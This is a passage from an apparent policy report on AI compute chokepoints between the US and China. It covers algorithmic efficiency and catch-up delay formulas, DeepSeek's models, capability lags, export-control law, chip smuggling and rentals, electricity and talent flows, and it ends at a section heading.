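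Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. The pace also depends on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

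The 13-fold figure is a poor choice of g for a country under an embargo because it includes cheaper hardware, which an embargo is meant to withhold. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing available per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.4 leaves about nine, but that still includes the effect of thinner profit margins. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* adds that some developers may train their models specifically for the benchmarks, and that few customers switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears.

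A low price for running a model is also a poor guide to how much computing it took to create. OpenAI had one of the world's largest computing budgets when it made Luna. After 2020, the cost of training a frontier model rose about 3.5-fold each year, even as old capabilities became cheaper, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

### Better algorithms help the leader too

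The main objection to relying on efficiency to remove a chokepoint is that a company with ten times as many chips as its rivals can use the same new methods and keep its tenfold advantage in chips.

Pilz and colleagues separate two results of the same improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance over time, so the largest investors move further ahead. Their formal model combines both sources of improvement:

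f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

The hardware function f_h converts an investment of i dollars into computing, and the algorithm function f_a converts that computing into performance. Both improve over time for everyone, so a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. This access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. By then, however, the largest developers were training models that could do far more than classify images.

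How the gap changes depends on whose computing grows. The largest training budgets have grown about fourfold a year. Suppose that the leader keeps up that pace, g is 3, and a rival starts with a tenth of the leader's computing and never gets any more. The rival matches today's best model in 2.1 years. It matches next year's best model 3.4 years after that model appears, and the following year's after 4.6 years. For a model that the leader trains s years from now, with the leader's computing growing by a factor k a year, the delay is:

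delay = (ln R + s × ln k) / ln g

If the rival's computing also grows fourfold a year, the rival stays about 11 months behind (ln 10 / ln 12 years).

Efficiency gains therefore undo a hard cut if the output level Q is a fixed capability, such as finding flaws in common software, because that capability becomes easier to reach every year. They don't undo the cut if Q is parity with the best American model, since better algorithms alone will not produce parity while the leader adopts them too.

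Pilz and colleagues identify an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which improvement has little value. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader's extra computing no longer helps and everyone else can catch up. The opposite applies in direct competition, such as financial trading, where a slightly better model may earn most of the profit.

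For dangerous capabilities, the useful definition depends on whether a defender can exploit a lead. A company with a better model may find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works as well in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. In that case the fixed threshold matters, and chip controls can only delay others from reaching it. At g = 3, a regulator who monitored every training run above 10²⁵ operations would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²³ after three years to catch the same capability. Many more organisations could afford a run of that size.

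### Whether new methods spread

In the formula, the rival gets every improvement immediately, but companies increasingly keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which revealed almost nothing about the model's design or training. They argue that methods have since spread mainly through employees who change jobs, along with leaks and independent discovery.

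*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concedes that secrecy could greatly slow the progress available to smaller developers, but argues that they still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared. If the shared part of g were only 1.2, however, a tenfold disadvantage would last more than 12 years.

When a company publishes a model's parameters, the numbers the model learns in training, others can match its capabilities without catch-up training. Anyone with enough hardware to run such an "open-weight" model can download and use it. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so downloading them helps third countries and small groups more than it helps China's leading developers.

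### Whether the gains depend on scale

A new method may also be worth less to a developer with fewer chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the Transformer design itself, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over its predecessor, the LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, the paper could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

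They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they attribute 88 percent of the gain they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes are worth more in larger models.

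This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and leading models have hundreds of billions or more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a similar effect to be negligible in data on published models. But the controlled experiments are better evidence on the switch to Transformers, since developers of published models changed many things at once.

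A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years means that g was at most about 1.5 for small models. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage would last at least five and a half years. However, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing in 2026 is not limited to small models. If the largest budgets kept growing about fourfold a year, it would have more computing than the leader had in 2023 and could benefit fully from every improvement that worked at that scale. Slow gains for small models therefore hurt universities and hobbyists more than large Chinese companies.

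*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out an extreme version of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only until their quality reaches the level of the available computing. If A is 100 for both, a leader with T = 100 has a capability of 10,000, while a rival with T = 10 has 100. The rival has a tenth of the leader's computing but a hundredth of its capability, and better algorithms won't help it until it gets more chips. If real AI worked this way, an embargo could keep its target below even a fixed threshold.

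The same paper offers a less discouraging explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers' budgets were growing, so they may have looked for, and found, methods that suit large budgets. Engineers with few chips have more reason to look for methods that work with few chips.

Finding more efficient methods can take a lot of computing, which favours the leader. Researchers at OpenAI published a rule in 2020 for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data. It recommended too little data, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. The mistake made little difference at the sizes they tested, and larger experiments at DeepMind led to a better rule two years later. A developer that could run only small experiments might never have noticed the problem.

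### What DeepSeek's models show

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer doing more with fewer chips. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, a month later. A timeline by the blogger manishklach (2026) lists claimed training costs of $5.5 million for V3 and under $6 million for R1, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. This "mixture of experts" design greatly reduces computation. The headline cost covers only the final training run, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. It excludes salaries, data, earlier experiments and the price of buying the cluster. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3 rather than from scratch.

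Even at face value, the saving was less surprising than it seemed. V3 came about 21 months after GPT-4. With g at 3 and hardware improving at its usual rate, the cost of matching GPT-4 should have fallen about 12-fold in that time. The headline costs, $100 million for GPT-4 and $5.5 million for V3, differ by a factor of 18, and V3 was the stronger model, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by much less than that gap suggests.

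DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, so neither model showed that China could manage without American hardware. According to the same timeline, DeepSeek then experimented with Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's for V3.2 in September 2025. V4 followed in April 2026. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its Ascend chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version (The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). DeepSeek did not disclose whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and according to Quartz (2026), nobody outside the company knows the split.

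V4 is good evidence for the access effect. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, and the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters to process each one. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives a total of about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵. DeepSeek therefore needed no more computing to pretrain V4-Pro than OpenAI did for a far weaker model three years earlier. The comparison leaves out training after pretraining, which may have taken much more computing for V4 than for GPT-4.

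### How far Chinese models lag

On Epoch AI's combined index of capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American.

Estimates of V4-Pro's lag vary by tester. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put V4-Pro about eight months behind. It also found that the model did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report implied, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

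Some analysts see hardly any gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes it as almost closed. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A gap in percent is hard to compare with one in months. As leading models approach a benchmark's maximum score, it can no longer measure the full difference between them, so the percentage gap narrows even if the lag in months stays the same.

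In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could now be as long as nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly hurt Chinese models, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main cause. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on its release in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lag of six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

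The lag is shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. If computing power grew fourfold a year on both sides and g were 3, a seven-month lag would imply that Chinese developers had about a quarter as much computing power for training as the leaders. Yet Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the gap in chip production is wider. Chinese developers narrow the hardware gap with foreign chips, including rented ones. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting accelerators in other Asian countries.

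Chinese developers may also be learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of the computing used to train the stronger model. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively. Several leading Chinese labs deny that it explains their progress. If distillation contributes much, part of the catch-up depends on access to American models, which their owners can restrict. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty with such measures. Distillation is also more useful for following a leader than for overtaking one.

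### Computing for running models

Training a model takes one large burst of computing, but every use of it afterwards takes more. Efficiency reduces the computing needed for each answer, yet it may increase the total. If efficiency rises m-fold and the price falls in proportion, total computing changes by a factor of:

m^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. After a tenfold improvement, total computing would halve if ε were 0.7 and double if it were 1.3.

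Recent spending looks more like the second case. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, even as the price of a given capability fell sharply. These figures don't measure ε cleanly, because models also gained new capabilities and the spending includes training. Much of the new demand comes from agents, which need far more computing for a task than a chatbot needs for a reply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

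Efficiency can still relieve a particular shortage. DeepSeek says that, with a very long input, V4-Pro needs only a tenth as much memory as V3.2 to keep track of the text, which saves scarce HBM. But the model's 1.6 trillion parameters must also fit in memory. At one byte each, the parameters alone would need 12 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators, which hold 144 gigabytes apiece. Those chips also move data at about a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's Rubin, which slows the model's answers.

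A country with fewer accelerators than its rival could therefore train a model close to the frontier and still be unable to run nearly as many copies. This matters little if the concern is one group using one model to design a weapon. It matters much more if power depends on millions of agents doing research or defending computer networks, because the country with more accelerators can run more agents even if both sides' models are equally good.

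## Who can close a cut: law, allies, leakage, power and talent

To use a cut set against a target, a government has to stop every supplier in the set from selling to that target. Washington can forbid Nvidia to sell accelerators to a Chinese company, but no government can order every power plant, turbine maker and grid operator to stop serving data centres. The government needs legal power over each supplier, or allies who have that power, and a way to detect goods that reach the target anyway. All the governments involved must also be willing to bear the losses.

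### From suppliers to governments

The simplified graph by country gave each supplier one home government, but several governments may be able to stop the same company. Let J(i) be the set of governments that can stop supplier i. A coalition of governments G can close a cut C if it includes at least one of them for every supplier in the cut:

J(i) ∩ G ≠ ∅ for every i in C

The table shows the smallest coalitions under two assumptions. In the middle column, each government can stop only the companies based in its own country. In the last column, the United States can also stop foreign companies that rely on American technology.

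| Cut | Home governments only | With American reach abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines: {ASML} | Netherlands | Netherlands, or United States |
| Immersion DUV machines: {ASML, Nikon} | Netherlands and Japan | Netherlands and Japan, or United States |
| HBM: {SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron} | South Korea and United States | United States |
| Leading-edge logic: {TSMC, Samsung, Intel} | Taiwan, South Korea and United States | United States |
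| Gallium: {Chinese producers} | China | China |

If suppliers were bound only by their home countries' laws, South Korea could veto an HBM embargo and Japan could undermine a ban on immersion DUV machines. The extraterritorial reach of US law removes both obstacles in theory, but it doesn't help with gallium. Akimitsu notes that antitrust law can't help there either, because the most concentrated layers of the supply chain are in foreign or state hands.

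How many governments have to agree to a ban depends on whether their suppliers are alternatives or complements. If a Chinese fab can buy an etching machine from either Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron, an American ban achieves little until Japan adopts one too, so the more permissive government sets the effective rule. If the fab needs both a Dutch scanner and an American inspection tool, a ban by either government is enough.

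The table also leaves out the target's own suppliers. Once CXMT can make usable HBM, it belongs in the cut as a fourth member, and only Beijing can stop it from supplying HBM. Other governments can still withhold the tools and chemicals CXMT buys abroad, but they can no longer close the HBM cut completely.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over goods that never enter its territory. The rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it. Every leading fab uses American chip-design software or American tools, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

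Under a separate test, the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is normally subject to American export law only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, often 25 percent. For the most sensitive goods, BIS can lower that share to zero.

Foreign companies obey US export controls mainly because they need American inputs. ASML, for example, builds its light sources in San Diego, so the US government could block the export of an essential component. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, after the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei.

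Huawei nevertheless built its large stockpile of TSMC logic chips. The legal power was adequate, but nobody detected the real customer in time. BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the company making or packaging it can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule that narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

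### Why Dutch and Japanese consent matters

The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019, after pressure from the US government, and extended the block to the best DUV machines in 2023. Dutch officials license the exports, inspect the shipments and can prosecute a Dutch company that breaks the rules. Without their help, American officials would have to enforce a ban by threatening to cut off ASML's supply of parts.

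Servicing is the largest remaining difference between the allies' export rules. American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). They bought heavily while they could, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. The equipment needs spare parts, software and skilled maintenance for as long as it runs, so a servicing ban would affect machines already installed.

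### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two restrictions in the early text. One would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China; a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools was soon dropped. The other would require suppliers to get a licence to sell equipment, spare parts or technical support to SMIC, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei or any of their subsidiaries and affiliates. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

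The early text gave the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the Netherlands, Japan and other allies. If the talks failed, Washington would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. In December, Hindustan Times reported the allies' deadline as eight months.

The bill would also write existing controls into law. A president can currently loosen most of them through the Commerce Department, but ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could undo the new restrictions on its own.

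On December 3, 2026, the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The package still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. This would return to officials some of the discretion the bill was meant to remove, and the effect on China's existing machines would depend on how many licences they grant.

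The Dutch government told Politico that the reach of the US bill to curb ASML's exports was "unacceptable" between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

ASML would probably comply if the bill became law, because it cannot build its machines without American parts. But forced compliance may be worth less than agreement, because Washington depends on Dutch officials to spot suspicious buyers and to keep former employees from taking secrets abroad. Those officials have less reason to help with a policy their own government rejects.

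### Opening and closing the market for accelerators

American decisions about Nvidia's chips show how quickly policy can open a cut without any change in technology. Throughout 2025 and 2026, Chinese companies could not make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 accelerator in quantity, but their legal access to Nvidia's products changed repeatedly.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts advanced AI chips | Nvidia sells China slower versions |
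| October 2023 | Washington tightens the limits | Nvidia designs the H20 to comply |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Legal sales stop |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction | Beijing then restricts imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese buyers may have the H200 | Nvidia prepares to sell it |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 exports | Washington approves ten buyers, but Beijing holds back most imports |
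| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 and related chips to China | No further sales in its forecast |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders back a ban on selling newer Blackwell chips | Not yet law |

The H20 alone left a substantial gap in the export controls. Before the April 2025 restriction, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of these chips, which together had as much computing power as about 220,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

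The H200 rule could have had a much larger effect. It allowed Nvidia to export up to half as many chips to China as it sold to American customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule also required independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers and proof that American customers would not face shortages. Eligible chips entering the United States bound for China faced a 25 percent tariff. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, which would have given Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year.

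Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. In November, around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. About 40,000 had entered, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). By the Institute for Progress's figures, those 40,000 equal only about a sixth of a year's Chinese production.

Trade through an opened cut therefore needs a willing buyer as well as a willing seller. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but Beijing wanted them to use domestic ones. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping its shipments in November. It had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter, and its chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

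Washington has kept the newer Blackwell chips out of China. Nvidia asked to sell them there but did not get approval (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). The Institute for Progress calculated that the B30A, a cut-down version, would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package as the MATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

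China's own production could not have filled the gap. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. While domestic supply is that small, one US licensing decision can matter more to Chinese developers than a year of work at SMIC, if Beijing lets the chips in.

### How much gets through

Chinese companies also obtain restricted computing power from smuggled chips and chips they rent in other countries. Analysts measure both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

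CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, made an early estimate of chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports a much higher one from SemiAnalysis. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* covers China's whole supply of compute, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) covers rentals.

| Channel and period | Best estimate | Range | Source |
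|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | CNAS |
| Smuggled, 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI |
| Smuggled, to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled, published November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | Not given | SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware |
| Rented abroad, published May 2026 | 670,000 H100-equivalents | Not given | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |
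| Rented abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Not given | ChinaTalk |

The three lower smuggling estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Epoch AI's range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and its model allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China.

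Trade statistics give a rough check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is large, though customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

SemiAnalysis's figure could mean up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware. That would exceed Epoch AI's range if most were from the newer, faster generation. But SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after Epoch AI's period ended and did not explain how it converted chips into gigawatts.

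Renting chips was generally legal until November 2026, so it is better documented. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved computing power under contracts of five to seven years.

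### What leakage does to a cut

Epoch AI's best estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power inside China, which implies a total there of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies rent another 670,000 abroad, bringing the total to 2.67 million. Smuggling and renting account for half of that (Grunewald similarly estimates "almost half"), so they have roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies.

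Under the catch-up formula, doubling a developer's computing power saves it ln 2 / ln 3 years, or between seven and eight months, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. With Epoch AI's lowest and highest figures for smuggling, the saving ranges from about six months to eleven. This calculation treats all the chips as one pool, but many companies share them, and a few hundred chips in a small data centre cannot train a leading model. Chips rented in large clusters are probably more useful for training than the same number of scattered, smuggled chips.

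Leakage has helped China much less relative to the rest of the world. Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips is only 3 percent of the global stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling and renting together raised Chinese companies' share from about 6 percent to 12 percent. Leakage on this scale therefore helps China more with training a capable model than with running as many AI agents as the United States.

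Governments can close the rental channel more quickly than the smuggling channel, because the owner of a rented chip can end the customer's access, while a smuggled chip is hard to recover. The United States began to close the rental channel on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says its new rule aligns restrictions on remote access with those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's Japanese contract covers 20 times as many chips, and they are newer than the H100.

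The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by dividing its customers among several buildings. It has no *de minimis* exception for foreign products that contain American chips. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Another exception covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. This exception may be hard to police because the same chips can run a language model.

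Officials still need to know where the chips are and who uses them. When Nvidia checked the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had reportedly imported. Nvidia needed repeated visits before it could say that it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills in the defence package, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some other way to monitor inventory.

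### The cost of closing a cut

Governments that close a cut also lose sales. The losses differ greatly between companies, which helps explain why allies disagree.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of its revenue in its latest quarter. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia another $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. As with HBM in 2025, the shortage means that the seller loses little revenue from an embargo.

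ASML has less protection. China accounted for 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend even more on Chinese customers. Under the MATCH Act, Congress would make the decision, but Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the cost.

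Some of the harm would fall on buyers outside the AI industry. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in large numbers in cars and household electronics. Its fabs need DUV machines to expand that production, so a broad ban could raise prices for carmakers. It could also reduce the new supply of older memory chips during a severe shortage.

Retaliation can spread the harm further. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule without specifying any. China also has decrees that penalise companies for complying with foreign sanctions, according to IO+, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law. China's rare-earth controls had already helped make the US government back down in 2025.

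These costs make it harder to know whether a threat is credible. The United States can almost certainly stop ASML from servicing a Chinese fab, because refusing would do ASML too much harm. It is much less certain that the United States would do so during a dispute over magnets, with car plants closing in Michigan or Illinois. A coalition's threats are harder still to judge, because any member might back down and Beijing can target the one with the most to lose.

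### Electricity: a limit without a controller

Electricity limits American data centres as severely as any chip component, but no single party controls it. Besides the five-year wait for a grid connection, developers face equipment shortages. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 many new customers had to wait until around the end of the decade for one. Large transformers often took more than two years to arrive.

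The three turbine makers supply only one way to generate electricity, so they do not form another cut of order three that the American, German and Japanese governments could close. Without new turbines, existing plants would keep running, and a data-centre company could turn to solar panels, batteries, smaller engines or another region's grid. Each of these has its own queue, and most have several suppliers. A minimal cut for American electricity as a whole would have so many members that only a war or a general grid failure could close it.

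Many smaller parties, including utilities, state regulators, landowners and local residents, can delay one site. In a dependency graph, each is a single point of failure for one building but not for the national supply.

Congress has tried to reduce these delays. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, shortens environmental reviews and limits who can challenge them in court. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains that the law sets a 150-day limit on several kinds of legal challenge. The law also restricts the federal government's ability to stop a project by revoking permits that an earlier administration granted.

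Under the law, federal regulators will require new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). Developers who generate power on site can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they still have to wait for turbines. Officials expect the law to unlock $1.5 trillion of investment in energy. The law may speed up permitting within months, but factories still have to build the turbines and transformers.

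China has far fewer problems of this kind. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States. At the signing, Trump said that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years and the United States only one.

Cheap and plentiful electricity partly makes up for China's weaker accelerators, because a company can run more of them and pay a larger power bill. But it can't replace the accelerators that Huawei lacks the HBM to build. China could probably power many more accelerators than it can obtain, while American companies could use more chips if they had more power plants.

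### Talent: people who carry knowledge across a cut

Skilled people are scarce throughout the chip industry. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed seven semiconductor experts, who rated people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in developing chipmaking equipment, according to AI Futures Project. The sample is small, but later events support the experts' assessment.

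The former ASML employees who worked on China's EUV prototype brought tacit knowledge that engineers learn by adjusting a machine for years and seldom write down. The project also employs about 100 recent graduates to take components apart and reproduce them, and pays bonuses to those who reassemble a part successfully. Experienced engineers can tell these graduates which details matter.

Liang Mong-song had a similar influence on SMIC. Liang helped develop several generations of chips at TSMC before moving to Samsung. TSMC sued, and a Taiwanese court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The ruling delayed that move but did not stop Liang from taking the same knowledge to SMIC in 2017, where Liang became co-chief executive. AI Futures Project credits Liang and the engineers who followed with making SMIC a global competitor.

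AI researchers move between countries too. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field, and found that 47 percent had taken their first degree in China. Of the whole group, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, compared with 59 and 11 percent in 2019. American laboratories still attracted many Chinese graduates in 2022, but more of them had found work at home than three years earlier.

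Governments can restrict the movement of talent in several ways. The American controls of October 2022 barred US citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Taiwan requires people who work on certain government-funded technologies to get permission before they travel to China. Governments can also refuse visas, but a foreign researcher who is turned away may join a rival's laboratory instead.

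Employers have limited control over staff who leave. ASML restricts which employees can work on EUV systems, but data-privacy laws make it harder for the company to track former employees. It also struggles to enforce employment contracts once they are in China.

People alone rarely form a cut for a mature technology. ASML can lose one engineer and keep building machines because colleagues know much of the same work. When that engineer joins a Chinese company, the company gains some of ASML's knowledge while ASML keeps most of it. Unlike a machine, knowledge can be used in both places at once. In a dependency graph, the engineer's move slowly adds an alternative supplier to an OR node.

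If only a small team knows how to do something, such as correct a fault in a new type of mirror, losing that team could stop production until others learn the skill. Companies try to avoid this dependence by training successors and recording methods, so such a cut usually weakens within a few years.

ASML's machines in China depend on engineers who visit the fabs, diagnose faults and replace parts. If Washington refuses servicing licences under the MATCH Act, it will withhold skilled labour as well as components. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, expects the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna to respond by hiring ASML's local staff, dismantling the machines and studying their data. Those engineers could then help China manage without ASML.

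## Whether a control point lasts once it is used

A government that uses a chokepoint may make it useful for less time, because the threat of losing an input gives buyers a reason to secure their own supply. For example, a Chinese fab that expects to lose ASML's service engineers has a good reason to hire some of them first. Researchers who have studied the same American export controls disagree about how large this effect is, and therefore about whether the controls were a mistake.

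### How a ban helps the substitute

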